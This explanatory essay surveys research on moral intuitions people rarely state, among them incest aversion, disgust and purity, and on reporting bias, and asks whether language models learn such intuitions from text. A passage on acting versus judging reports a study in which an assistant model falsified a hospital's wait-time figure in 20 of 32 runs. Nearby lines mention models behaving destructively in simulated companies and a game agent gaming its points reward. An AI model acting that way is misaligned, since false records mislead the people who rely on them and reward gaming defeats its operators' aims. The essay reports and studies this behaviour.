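# Moral intuitions people rarely put into words, and whether language models learn them from text

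## What these intuitions are and what it would mean for a model to acquire them

A tacit moral intuition is a quick moral reaction that people widely share, seldom state and often cannot justify. Suppose a family's dog dies, and the family cooks and eats it at home. The meal hurts nobody, yet most people who hear about it think the family did something wrong. *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) describes a study that presented this and similar cases to Americans and Brazilians. In both countries, most participants agreed that the acts harmed no one but usually still called them wrong.

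Hardly anyone has had occasion to write down that people should not eat their own pets. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns mostly from text. Its training material includes recipes, veterinary advice and a great many sad stories about dogs. Would a system built from that material produce anything like the human reaction, and what would count as having it? (Psychologists have since published the dog story many times over, so a model's answer to that particular story proves little.)

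Haidt defines a moral intuition as a moral judgment that appears suddenly in consciousness, with a feeling of good or bad, and without any awareness of having searched for evidence, weighed it or drawn a conclusion. A moral intuition is tacit if people also rarely put it into words. Many moral intuitions aren't tacit, such as the sense that murder is wrong, which comes just as quickly but which people often state.

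Calling something an intuition in this sense describes people without saying whether they are right. Haidt says this explicitly, and cites work by the psychologist Jonathan Baron showing that people who follow their moral intuitions often cause poor or even disastrous results in public policy.

### Why people leave them unsaid

Some intuitions are too obvious to mention. For example, hosts do not ask their guests to avoid hurting the cat. Writers leave out what their readers already assume, so text over-represents the unusual. Researchers call this reporting bias.

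Other intuitions go unstated because they are embarrassing to discuss. An adult who feels revulsion at the thought of sex with a brother or sister can easily notice and describe the feeling, but has few occasions to do so and good social reasons not to. Writing on the subject therefore comes disproportionately from places where manners allow it, such as statutes, clinical reports, fiction and anonymous posts.

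In other cases, people don't know what their intuition is based on. Haidt claims that people become aware of the outcome of an intuitive process but not of the process itself. When interviewers pressed people for reasons for their verdicts on sexual taboos, they stuttered, laughed and expressed surprise at finding none, but kept their verdicts. This pattern is known as moral dumbfounding. Psychologists disagree about how far it goes. Elliot Turiel and colleagues asked young adults about abortion, pornography, incest and homosexuality, and found that those who condemned an act also described harms it would cause, while those who accepted it generally described none. They concluded that beliefs about harm shape the verdict. Haidt answers that the same correlation would appear if the gut reaction came first and produced the belief, though he presents this only as a plausible alternative.

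What a model could learn about an intuition depends on why people rarely state it. If the intuition is obvious, few texts state it outright, but characters in many stories act on it. If it is embarrassing, the statements that people do write are a skewed sample. If people can't tell what their reaction is based on, text may contain the verdict many times, along with reasons they made up afterwards. A model trained on that text could reproduce both the verdict and the usual reasons, but its explanation would account for the human reaction no better than people's own explanations do.

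### Instinct blindness

The evolutionary psychologists Cosmides and Tooby (1994), in *Beyond intuition and instinct blindness*, offer an explanation for why people overlook so much of their own moral thinking. They argue that people don't notice mental processes that work well, because these produce results so quickly and smoothly that there seems to be nothing to explain. They call this instinct blindness and include moral outrage among the reactions it hides.

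Cosmides and Tooby start from the premise that a specialised mental process produces some inferences and, just as importantly, not others. For example, it seems natural that someone struck by bad luck deserves help and that someone who loafs and lives off others does not. The reverse, that the loafer deserves help and the unlucky person deserves nothing, contains no logical contradiction but sounds eccentric. Cosmides and Tooby compare this to grammar. English speakers reject "Alice might slowly" without being able to state the rule it breaks, and people reject the reversed inference in much the same way. The rule is hard to study because nobody spontaneously thinks the reversed thought, so nobody notices its absence, and without that contrast people don't see the pattern in what they do think.

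As evidence of this hidden structure, Cosmides and Tooby cite the Wason selection task, a reasoning puzzle in which participants decide which cases to check for violations of an "if-then" rule. Given a rule such as "if a person is a Leo, then that person is brave", fewer than 10% of participants see that they need to check the Leos and the cowards. When the rule concerns a benefit that someone has to earn, and breaking it amounts to cheating, 70 to 90% get the answer right, even if the rule is as strange as requiring a facial tattoo before eating cassava root. Cosmides and Tooby take the difference as a sign of evolved circuits for detecting cheaters and report ruling out several rival explanations, including familiarity. Instinct blindness could occur without such circuits, since a habit learned thoroughly in childhood could go unnoticed for the same reason, whatever role natural selection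 played.

Their remedy is to look at minds that work differently. In their primer *Evolutionary Psychology*, Cosmides and Tooby (1993) give the example of a female dung fly, which is drawn to a pile of dung because she lays her eggs there. The disgust a person feels at the same pile must therefore come from the person's nervous system, not from the dung. In the 1994 paper they also recommend looking at "electronic minds", noting that computer languages helped linguists see that human grammars could have been different. A language model is an odd candidate for this role because it is not human, but human writing shaped it, and that writing has the same blind spots.

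Whether an intuition evolved is a separate question from whether people put it into words. Avoidance of excrement very probably has an evolutionary basis, yet hygiene leaflets spell it out. Aversion to sex between siblings may owe something to the Westermarck effect, the sexual aversion said to develop between people raised together in early childhood, and the corresponding prohibition appears in written law. People also recoil quickly from cleaning a toilet with the national flag, one of Haidt's examples of harmless but offensive acts, although national flags are cultural inventions too recent for anyone to have evolved a reaction to them in particular. Cosmides and Tooby reject the choice between evolved and learned as a false dichotomy, since an evolved mechanism may need learning to work. For a model that learns from text, an intuition's origin matters less than the traces it leaves in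 writing.

### How developers build a language model

Developers begin with a neural network, a mathematical function containing billions of adjustable numbers, and a very large collection of text. The network receives a passage that breaks off and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. One of Cosmides and Tooby's examples begins "I love my daughter. If you hurt her, I'll" and ends in "kill you", or in "kiss you" in the deviant version. An untrained network's probabilities don't systematically favour either ending. During training, an automatic procedure computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.001 gives one of about 6.9. The procedure then adjusts all the numbers slightly to lower the penalty,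 and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text.

The result is a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. Nothing in the procedure refers to right or wrong. A base model continues documents, so if someone types a question, it may well continue with another question. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it further on examples of good replies and on feedback from people or other AI models about which of several replies is better. The model can also pick up tacit intuitions at this stage. A human rater who recoils at a reply can mark it down without saying why, and training passes the preference on to the model. To find out whether an intuition came from text alone, researchers therefore have to look at base models as well as assistants. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) studies pretrained models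 for this kind of reason, looking for moral judgments that do not depend on human supervision.

A language model processes text through a series of layers, often several dozen, before it outputs probabilities. At each layer, it holds a list of numbers for each token, commonly thousands long, called the hidden state. The hidden state contains what the model has computed about the passage so far, including information that never appears in its reply. Researchers can record hidden states for many sentences, some about cruelty and some not, and fit a linear probe to tell the two groups apart. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total passes a threshold. If the probe sorts new sentences correctly, the hidden states contain information that separates the two groups.

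### Predicting, representing and acting

Researchers who ask whether models "have" human moral intuitions may mean any of several things, and evidence for one is weak evidence for another.

A model predicts an intuition if it gives the judgments that people give. The usual test is a vignette, a short story that a person or model judges. In the dog story, a model passes if it calls the meal wrong about as often as people do. Such agreement can be fragile. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) describes work in which language models reached "superhuman" scores on ethics datasets, but researchers could reverse the models' verdicts by rewording a case without changing its moral content.

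Some philosophers want more than matching verdicts. UAB Reporter (2026), a university news outlet, describes a paper in *Nature* in which Joshua May, researchers at Google DeepMind and others distinguish moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving appropriate answers based on the morally relevant considerations. They recommend testing models on cases the models cannot have encountered before, such as a puzzle about artificial insemination in which a father becomes his own half-brother. This standard is hard to apply to tacit intuitions, because people often cannot say which considerations their own reactions depend on. Researchers can still check whether the same changes to a story change both the model's verdict and people's.

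A model represents an intuition when its internal activity encodes that intuition. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) trained a separate linear probe for each of six moral categories, including harm, fairness and purity (the moral domain of disgust, degradation and taboo). It found that the categories overlapped inside open models but did not merge into a single signal that something is wrong. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work that could read such categories from hidden states, most clearly in the middle layers. A model might also represent an intuition that does not show in its answers. If post-training had taught an assistant to avoid condemning private choices, it could give a neutral reply about the dog while its hidden states still distinguished that story from one about a roast chicken.

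A model acts on an intuition when the intuition governs what it does, for instance when it runs a computer program, fills in a form or spends money on someone's behalf. In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) describes a clear case in which OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open assistant model, acted against its own judgment. In one scenario, Dana works in a hospital's administration office. The average emergency-room wait is thirty-eight minutes, the state pays a bonus for anything below thirty, and three jobs, including Dana's, depend on the bonus. Dana can enter the true figure, enter twenty-nine, or ask for an extension. When the prompt described Dana in the third person and asked which option was right, the model consistently picked the true figure. When the prompt put the model in Dana's place and told it to reply with only a letter, it entered the false figure in 20 of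 32 runs. When Reblitz-Richardson replaced the sentences about the bonus and the jobs with mundane ones, the model no longer entered the false figure in most runs.

Across the scenarios that passed the study's screening, this model took an action it had judged wrong about one time in five. Haste may explain some of the gap, because the model reasoned in writing before it judged but had to act at once. Letting it think about the stakes first brought its actions closer to its judgments. Three of the five assistant models in the study showed no detectable gap. People also state the norm against falsifying records all the time, so the case shows that the senses can separate, but not how they do so for tacit intuitions. Reblitz-Richardson also reports from earlier work that these models already form a broad representation of morality as base models, whereas their refusals draw only on a narrow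 part of it concerned with harm. If that holds more widely, it would be unsurprising for models to represent purity without acting on it.

People show a similar split. According to *Rational, emotional, or both?*, a paper on psychopathy and moral decisions, one explanation for the field's mixed findings is that people high in psychopathy can tell right from wrong but lack the motivation to act on it. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the gap between models' moral judgment and their behavior grows sharply once they work as autonomous agents. It also concludes that some models that scored well on moral judgment tests behaved destructively in simulated companies when their goals conflicted.

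### Why an unspecified intuition matters

People rely on unstated terms whenever they delegate. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give the example of a contract to deliver a hundred pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Neither party means it to require delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas, even though the contract doesn't state these exceptions. Law and shared culture fill such gaps with implied terms. The instructions and reward signals that developers give an AI system have gaps for much the same reasons, including that no designer can think of every circumstance, but the system may lack the background to fill them. In one boat-racing game, OpenAI rewarded a learning system for points, and it circled the targets that gave points and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard errors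 of this kind as routine and largely unavoidable.

Tacit moral intuitions are a hard case of the same problem. A designer who forgets the hurricane can remember it on reflection, but instinct blindness gives the designer little reason to reflect. A model that lacks one of these intuitions may violate it without having been warned, and the people affected may struggle to explain why they object. Developers need not want a model to act on every human aversion, since some intuitions make bad policy, but they would still want it to predict the aversion so that it could foresee the offence.

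Current tests mostly cover more practical expectations. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) gave AI agents 205 simulated tasks with requirements that a user would expect but not mention. For example, an agent asked to delete old documents to free up space should keep active projects and files with no backup. The best of 16 models met every requirement in 48.3% of the tasks. The test includes only tasks that at least one leading model had failed, so the figure is a poor measure of how often agents go wrong in ordinary use, and developers have released stronger models since. *AM-Bench* (2026) found that agents complied less well when a task left its constraints unclear, and that they rarely asked for clarification. It advises users to state their constraints in advance rather than rely on the agent to infer them. Users can do this for file permissions, but not for an aversion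 they have never noticed having.

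## Where incest aversion and disgust come from in people

Evolutionary psychologists often cite the taboo on sex between siblings as the best example of a moral norm with a biological origin. Their explanation goes back to the Finnish philosopher and anthropologist Edward Westermarck, who proposed in 1891 that people who live very closely together from early childhood develop an innate aversion to sex with each other. On this account, natural selection favoured the aversion because ancestors who avoided inbreeding had healthier children. Instinct cannot detect kinship directly, so the aversion develops towards the people one grew up with, who are usually siblings. Westermarck also proposed that this widely shared feeling turned into moral disapproval, and then into custom and law. The sociologists Shor and Simchai (2009), in *Incest Avoidance, the Incest Taboo, and Social Cohesion*, call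 these the aversion hypothesis and the expression hypothesis. They dispute both, and point out that even if the aversion is real, it need not be the source of the taboo.

By 1920 few scholars agreed with Westermarck. Freud argued that a child's first sexual wishes are incestuous and that the taboo restrains them. Many anthropologists thought the taboo served to protect the family or to push people into alliances with other families. Opinion began to shift back toward Westermarck in the late 1960s, largely because of evidence from two unusual ways of raising children.

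### Marriages between people who grew up together

Siblings usually share a home, parents, genes and a taboo against incest, so it is hard to tell which of these produces the aversion. Researchers therefore looked for unrelated people who had grown up like siblings.

The anthropologist Arthur Wolf examined more than 14,000 marriages in northern Taiwan, where families arranged marriages in two ways. In a "major" marriage, the couple first met on their wedding day. In a "minor" marriage, a family adopted a young girl, raised her as a daughter and later married her to their son. According to Shor and Simchai's summary, major marriages produced 25% more children, and minor marriages ended in divorce 2.5 times as often. The younger the girl was at adoption, the fewer children the couple had and the more likely they were to divorce, especially if she had arrived before the age of three.

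Minor marriages may have been unhappy for other reasons. They brought less status and ceremony, and a girl might have suffered from the adoption itself or resented a boy whom her adoptive parents favoured. Low status alone would not explain why the age at adoption mattered, but resentment might, since a girl who arrived earlier had longer to build it up. Couples in minor marriages still had more than four children on average, which suggests reduced desire rather than revulsion.

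The other classic case comes from the kibbutzim, rural collective communities in Israel. Until the early 1980s, most of them raised children from birth in groups of the same age. The children ate, bathed and slept in a communal house and saw their parents for two to four hours a day. The anthropologist Joseph Shepher examined 2,769 marriages of people who had grown up this way and found only 14 between members of the same group. That is about 0.5%, compared with the roughly 4% Shepher calculated one would expect in small groups. None of the 14 couples had spent all of their first six years together. Shepher concluded that "negative imprinting" is complete by age six.

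Marriage records are a poor measure of desire, partly because most young people from kibbutzim served in the army before they married and met other partners there. Shor (2015), in *The Westermarck Hypothesis and the Israeli Kibbutzim*, cites a reanalysis by Hartung that found about as many marriages within groups as one would expect given the other partners available. Observers before Shepher had also described strict disapproval of sex within the group, which one of them compared to the taboo between brother and sister, although Shepher maintained that parents welcomed marriages within the group.

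Shor and Simchai interviewed 60 adults from 22 kibbutzim, all of whom had spent at least their first six years in the communal system. A third recalled strong attraction to at least one member of their group, and another fifth recalled moderate attraction. Only two reported aversion. Many said they had avoided romance because it could split the group, or because a rejection would be awkward among people who had to keep living together. Shor and Simchai therefore propose that people in small, close-knit groups they did not choose suppress sexual feelings to protect the group.

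However, their question was a weak test of aversion. The average interviewee had about six peers of the opposite sex, and someone can be attracted to one of them while finding the group as a whole less attractive than strangers. Shor later acknowledged that the study didn't compare attraction to peers with attraction to strangers. Other critics, Maryanski, Sanderson and Russell, argued that many interviewees grew up after the 1970s reforms, when children spent more time with their families. In *Exposing the Myth of Sexual Aversion in the Israeli Kibbutzim*, Shor and Simchai (2012) replied that they had excluded anyone who slept at home before the age of six. They also wrote that growing up together may well dampen attraction through simple habituation. Their interviews count against the stronger claim that it reliably produces aversion.

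Bevc and Silverman (1993), in *Early proximity and intimacy between siblings and incestuous behavior*, found that siblings who had spent more than a year apart during the first six years were more likely to have attempted or completed intercourse with each other, but less likely to have engaged in other sexual activity. They suggest that early closeness may block the acts that could lead to pregnancy without removing sexual interest in general.

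### How people might detect their kin

An instinct against inbreeding needs a way to tell who is a relative. Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, propose that the mind estimates relatedness from cues that reliably indicated kinship among ancestral hunter-gatherers.

According to their model, the mind tracks two cues that another child is a sibling. One is how long the two children live together while both receive parental care. The other, which they call maternal perinatal association, is seeing one's own mother care for that child as a newborn. This second cue is nearly conclusive, but only the older sibling can observe it, so the younger one has to rely on years spent together. The mind combines the cues into one estimate, the kinship index, and gives the maternal cue priority whenever it is available. The index feeds two separate systems,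 one that governs how much a person will do for the sibling and one that governs sexual aversion. Condemnation of incest between other people follows as a by-product.

According to the model, the same facts about a person's childhood should predict both how willing they are to give a brother a kidney and how disgusted they are by the thought of kissing him. To test this, Lieberman and colleagues surveyed more than 600 people. Participants reported how many favours they had done each sibling in the past month and whether they would donate a kidney to that sibling. They also rated or ranked their disgust at sexual contact with a sibling, and ranked the moral wrongness of 19 acts, including consensual sex and marriage between a brother and sister.

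The table gives the correlation between years lived together and each reaction. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship.

| Reaction | Without the maternal cue | With the maternal cue |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism towards the sibling | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Condemnation of sibling incest by others | 0.38 | −0.01 |
| Disgust at sexual contact with the sibling (ranking) | 0.33 | −0.10 |
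| Disgust at sexual contact with the sibling (men's ratings) | 0.24 | −0.18 |

As predicted, years of living together affected altruism and aversion only in people who lacked the maternal cue. People who had the cue showed high levels of both, however long they had lived with the sibling. Those without it needed roughly 14 to 18 years of living together to reach the same levels. Kidney donation and sexual disgust followed the same pattern, which would be a strange coincidence if nothing connected them, and this is the best evidence for a single underlying index.

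The moral results rest on fewer people. The 0.38 comes from 47 participants, and an interaction test found no statistically significant difference in moral condemnation between people with and without the maternal cue. The students who ranked the 19 acts were also the sample for an earlier paper, *Does morality have a biological basis?* (Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides, 2003), so the two papers are not independent confirmations. Among the 112 students in the earlier paper who had a sibling of the opposite sex, years lived with such siblings correlated with condemnation of sibling incest at 0.29, which accounts for about 8% of the variation (0.29 squared).

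Several checks make it less likely that some other feature of the family explains the link. If stable or traditional households produced stricter morals, years spent with a same-sex sibling should predict condemnation just as well, but that correlation was only 0.01. The link became slightly stronger after controlling for how restrictive the students thought their parents were about sex. Among the 13 students whose only opposite-sex siblings were step or adoptive, the correlation was 0.61, though the sample is too small for a precise estimate.

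People do not seem to know that they use these cues. Lieberman and colleagues did not ask participants about this, but inferred it because years together predicted sexual aversion better than participants' beliefs about who was related to them did. Among younger siblings in the 2007 study, those beliefs predicted none of the three measures of aversion once the researchers controlled for years together, though they still predicted altruism. When people explain why incest is wrong, they often mention birth defects or psychological harm, or say that it is wrong in principle. They would not think to cite the years they lived with their own siblings as a reason against incest between a brother and sister they don't know.

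Lieberman and colleagues measured the maternal cue indirectly. They counted it as present if the participant had lived with the sibling since the sibling's birth and was certain that they had the same biological mother. They did not record whether the participant had watched their mother nurse a baby. The two conditions together predicted altruism better than either alone, but they acknowledge that an unidentified cue that closely tracks this combination could explain the result.

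Researchers also disagree about timing. In the 2003 data, the years after age ten added to the effect for men but not for women, which does not fit Shepher's idea that the process ends at six. *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?* supports an early window for men who lacked the maternal cue. Among these men, those within about three years of a sister's age showed a stronger aversion to sibling incest.

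### From a private aversion to a public rule

In *Are moral norms rooted in instincts?* (2020), the philosopher Nathan Cofnas argues that even if the aversion is real, it cannot explain the taboo. He builds on two older objections. One, from Bernard Williams, is that people feel the aversion toward those they grew up with, whereas the taboo applies to siblings, including siblings who have never met. If the instinct had produced a rule, it should have been a rule against sex between childhood housemates. Cofnas calls this the representation problem.

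Wolf accepted that the aversion exists but raised what Cofnas calls the moralization problem, which is that not wanting to do something is different from thinking that nobody should do it. Cofnas compares the aversion to parental love. An instinct to favour one's own children gives a parent no reason to want other parents to favour theirs, and many societies have rules against nepotism.

Neven Sesardic answers the first objection by separating what causes a feeling from what people think causes it. A man repelled by the idea of sex with his sister will attribute the feeling to her being his sister, because that is the obvious category, and not to their having spent early childhood together. Cofnas replies that "sister" is an obvious category partly because societies already have rules about sisters, so Sesardic assumes some of what needs explaining. This reply is only partly convincing, since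 Cofnas accepts that early humans might have found it natural to group together the children of one mother.

Lieberman and colleagues offer two possible answers to the second objection. Most people an ancestor could influence were relatives, so a mechanism that also discouraged incest among others could have been advantageous. Or people may imagine themselves in the couple's place and feel disgust on their behalf.

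Kibbutz peer groups offer a test, because their members grew up together but were not siblings. In 2012, Lieberman and Thalma Lobel surveyed 49 people who had grown up in such groups and concluded that their personal aversions shaped their moral views. Cofnas reads the same data differently. In the first of the two samples, people who had lived longer with opposite-sex peers were no more likely to condemn sex between peers. In the second, they did rank it as slightly worse, with a correlation of 0.34. But when participants ranked ten acts from most to least wrong, sex between kibbutz classmates had an average rank of 8.86, making it less wrong than speeding, at 6.66. Sex between a brother and sister averaged 3.76, even though participants had spent far more of their childhood with their classmates than with their siblings. Shor adds that the effect on attraction held only for men. Women who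 had lived longer with a male peer found the idea of sex with him more appealing.

The kibbutz rankings are strong evidence that people's moral verdicts mostly follow the social category, but the correlations among American students suggest that childhood has some influence too. In the 2003 paper, students who had never lived with their opposite-sex siblings ranked sibling incest 9.4 out of 19 on average, where 19 was the worst. Even they placed it in the middle of a list that included murder and bank robbery. Students who had lived with their opposite-sex siblings ranked it 11.5. The rule seems to come from the surrounding culture, with a person's own childhood making the condemnation somewhat stronger or weaker.

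Cofnas favours the idea that so many cultures have an incest taboo because people noticed the effects of inbreeding on children. The anthropologist William Durham surveyed 60 societies and found that 20 had some version of the belief that incest produces unhealthy offspring. Cofnas's idea would explain why the taboo is about siblings and why people care what others do, since a small community has to support a disabled child whoever the parents are. It explains less well why the taboo survived in the modern West during the decades before the 1960s, when most scientists denied that inbreeding was dangerous. Cofnas suggests that societies can keep a rule after forgetting the reason for it. Societies can also do without the taboo, since commoners in Roman Egypt seem to have preferred to marry their siblings for at least two and a half centuries.

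### Three kinds of disgust

People usually feel disgust at the thought of incest, and they use the same word for their reaction to mouldy food and corrupt politicians. The psychologist Joshua Tybur and colleagues divide disgust into three kinds by the problem each may have evolved to solve. Pathogen disgust keeps people away from likely sources of infection, such as faeces, rotten meat and open sores. Sexual disgust steers them away from partners and acts that would damage their chances of having healthy children, and close relatives are the standard example. Moral disgust is a reaction to people who lie, cheat or steal, and it may help others avoid them or join in condemning them.

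The division explains why disgust and moral condemnation often occur separately. Most people find it disgusting to eat pig brains or to pick one's nose in private, but few call either immoral. Experiments that expose people to an unrelated source of disgust, such as a bad smell, have at most a small effect on their moral judgments. Something besides disgust must lead people to judge a repellent act wrong, and psychologists disagree about what that is.

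### Is purity a separate moral domain?

According to moral foundations theory, which Haidt and others developed, people have several distinct moral systems, including one that responds to suffering and another that responds to violations of purity. On this view, someone can condemn breaking a taboo without believing that it hurts anyone.

The psychologist Kurt Gray and colleagues think that all moral judgment is based on perceived harm, so a person who condemns incest between consenting adults has some victim in mind, even if only a vague one. Gray and Keeney also criticised the evidence for a separate system for judging purity. The purity violations in psychologists' vignettes, such as drinking urine, were stranger and less serious than the harmful acts, such as poisoning. When Gray and Keeney accounted for this, an act's strangeness predicted judgments of a person's character better than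 whether the act was impure or harmful.

Much of the dispute has centred on accidents. In 2011, Liane Young and Rebecca Saxe reported that innocent intentions excuse harmful acts more than they excuse impure acts such as incest. People judged someone who unknowingly served peanuts to an allergic cousin much less harshly than someone who did it on purpose. They made less allowance for someone who didn't know that a sexual partner was a long-lost sibling. If people apply different rules to the two kinds of act, they may be using different mental systems to judge them.

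Sweetman and Newman (2020), in *Replicating different roles of intent across moral domains*, preregistered a repeat of one of these experiments with 400 people, five times the original number. They found the same pattern, with a slightly larger effect. But the experiment used only two stories, the cousin and the sibling, and each participant read one of them in either an intentional or an accidental version. The result could therefore reflect something peculiar to those stories. They suggest, for example, that an act may be so strange that it takes up the reader's attention, leaving less for what the person who did it knew.

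Two studies with better-matched stories found no significant effect. Parkinson and Byrne (2017) had characters pour a drink of either poisonous horse medicine or horse urine, but tested only 22 people. Kupfer and colleagues (2020) wrote 14 pairs of everyday offences. In one pair, a man leaving a crowded lift either presses the buttons for every floor or breaks wind. The 237 participants excused accidents to a similar degree for both types of offence, and the researchers concluded that the type made no difference.

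Sweetman and McManus, in *Stimulus-category confounds reduce, but do not explain, different roles of intent*, show that this conclusion was premature. With only 14 pairs of stories, the earlier study had at most a 25% chance of detecting a small effect, however many people took part. They expanded the set to 70 pairs and gave them to 226 people. Acting on purpose rather than by accident raised judgments of wrongness by 1.31 standard deviations for harmful acts and 1.04 for impure ones. The difference, 0.27, is about half a point on a seven-point scale, and it remained after they adjusted for how strange each act seemed. When they reanalysed the 2020 data with a statistical model better suited to rating scales, the difference became just significant there too.

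So intent probably does matter less for purity, but the difference is much smaller than the early studies suggested. Some of the new analyses were inconclusive about whether it is large enough to matter in practice. Participants also rated the impure acts as no less harmful than the harmful ones, as Gray's theory predicts. Sweetman and McManus say their results fit either several moral systems or a single system in which the weight of intent depends on the act.

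### What a learner from text would have to go on

If the kin-detection account is right, a language model lacks the inputs that produce the felt aversion, because it has no siblings and no childhood. Its training text contains many statements of the rule against incest, as well as textbook descriptions of the Westermarck effect, which the model can explain on request. But the text rarely gives both a person's moral view of incest and the number of years they lived with a brother or sister. The closest thing in ordinary writing may be someone saying they won't date a childhood friend because he is "like a brother to me".

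The biological rule and the feeling sometimes conflict. The rule forbids a relationship between a brother and sister who were separated at birth and meet as adults, but Westermarck's mechanism would not make them averse to it. The reverse is true of two unrelated children whom one couple adopted as babies and raised together. A model's judgments about such pairs could help show what it had learned.

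The kibbutz rankings suggest that people judge others mainly by the rule, so a model that had learned only the rule could predict the average verdict quite well. It would miss the differences between individuals that come from their childhoods, but those differences are small in the data on moral judgment.

It is harder for a language model to learn that an accident is a slightly weaker excuse when the offence is disgusting. Laws and proverbs often say that intentions matter, but hardly anyone writes down this qualification. A model could learn it only from how people write about particular cases, such as how much they blame a man who did not know that the woman he slept with was his sister.

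## How much of this gets written down

People think they talk about morality far more often than they do. A team of psychologists compared Americans' estimates of how much of their daily talk touches on morality with recordings of everyday conversation and with Facebook posts. The 581 people who gave estimates in an online survey put the share at 21.5% on average, across several ways of asking.

For the recordings, 542 other people carried a phone with an app that recorded short snippets of sound at random moments throughout the day. At least three trained assistants read each of the 50,961 transcripts, looking for talk about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority or purity, and for general moral words such as "right" and "wrong". They found moral content in 4.7% of the snippets. For Facebook, the team trained a classifier on about 7,000 hand-labelled posts and ran it on 111,886 posts from 3,822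 users. It marked 2.2% of those posts as having moral content.

The psychologists think much of the difference arises because moral conversations are memorable, people confuse what they said with what they wished they had said, and most like to think of themselves as moral. Part of the gap may also arise because the survey asked mostly about whole conversations, while the app recorded short snippets. If one friend briefly complains during an hour-long lunch about a colleague who cheats on expenses, the conversation touches on morality, but most snippets of it don't. The people recorded also weren't typical, since they included breast cancer patients and their partners, people who had recently separated, and volunteers in a meditation study.

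The coding would also miss many judgments that people convey without stating them. The assistants read transcripts, so they could not hear a sigh or a sarcastic tone. "She left the children with him" can be plain information or an accusation, depending on the tone of voice. Word choice can also convey a judgment. Someone who says "he put his mother in a home" probably disapproves a little, and someone who says "he found his mother a place in a home" probably doesn't, but neither sentence contains an obviously moral word. Text preserves word choice even though it loses tone of voice, so a language model may have more to learn from than these percentages suggest.

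Even if only 2% of a trillion words were moral talk, that would be 20 billion words. But tacit intuitions could still be rare in that text, because moral talk is concentrated on a few subjects. On Facebook, 47.5% of the moral posts concerned fairness and 31.4% concerned harm, while purity was much rarer. Purity did come up more often than fairness in the recordings, but the psychologists attribute this largely to the meditation volunteers, who may have talked more about spiritual matters.

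### Why people leave out the obvious

*Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) shows that word counts are a poor measure of how often things happen. In about a trillion words of web text collected around 2006, "murdered" appeared 2.8 million times, "breathed" 725,000 times and "hugged" 610,000 times. For people, "was late" appeared about 15 times as often as "was on time". In the United States in 2006, motorcycles crashed 101,474 times and aeroplanes 83 times, but web pages mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes.

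Gordon and Van Durme explain this with the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, the principle that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. Nobody says "I paid for the book and then I owned it", because the second half follows from the first. Asking someone not to do something unthinkable can also be rude, because it implies that they might. For the same reason, readers often infer from a written rule that someone has already done what it forbids, such as washing dishes in a fountain.

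People choose what to write partly for efficiency, but they also write about what interests them and what they value, even when it is unsurprising. Gordon and Van Durme give the example of forest fire reports, which mention the homes destroyed and the people hurt but seldom the number of chipmunks killed. Someone who read many such reports could work out whose deaths matter to the people writing them, though no reporter says so.

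Reporting bias distorts how often people seem to do something more than whether they seem to approve of it. A learner that treated word counts as event frequencies would conclude that people murder each other more often than they hug. It would be less likely to conclude that people approve of murder, since stories about murder are full of grief, police and trials. Norms that people almost never break are harder to learn from text, because there are few violations to write about.

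### The colour of bananas

Researchers measuring how reporting bias affects language models need facts they can check without relying on text. Colour is convenient because people agree on it and seldom mention it. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) built the CoDa dataset by asking online workers how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of 11 colours. They also counted phrases in Google's collection of digitised books, where "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana". A colour word came directly before the object's name in 5.6% of mentions of objects that usually have one colour, such as carrots, compared with 20.3% for objects that come in any colour, such as shirts.

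Choosing the colour that books most often put before an object's name gave the right answer for 43.9% of the one-colour objects, compared with 42.9% for the best language model tested. Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models*, extended the test to shape, material and size, and found that larger models did no better. They also showed how word counts can mislead. On Wikipedia, the colour most often paired with "penguin" is blue, because one species is called the blue penguin.

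All of these models were small by later standards. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, gave the same test to GPT-3 and PaLM, then among the largest language models. They had each model complete sentences such as "It is known that most bananas have the color", and compared the probabilities of the 11 colour words. After five worked examples, the largest GPT-3 model got 82.3% of the one-colour objects right, the largest PaLM 80.8%, and the smallest GPT-3 model 19.7%. Across all objects, the larger versions of PaLM agreed more with people (the correlation rose from 0.53 to 0.66) and slightly less with the word counts (from 0.62 to 0.60).

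Liu and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Longer passages may indicate an object's typical colour in ways that counts of two or three neighbouring words miss. Or the models may have learned how people use words like "most": plenty of writers mention a green banana, but few would write that most bananas are green. In either case, the text contained information about obvious facts that simple counting could not recover but a large enough model could use.

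This is encouraging for moral intuitions, but colour is an easier case because people do write down that bananas are yellow, for instance in picture books and on paint charts. There may be no similar source for the feeling that one shouldn't eat a dead pet.

### Asking for what people omit

By 2026, much of the work on reporting bias had moved to models that learn from images and captions. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* that someone who posts a photograph from a match is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to count the people in it. They estimated that of the roughly two billion captions in one web collection, only about 0.1% described where things were relative to each other, and about 0.1% described something as absent.

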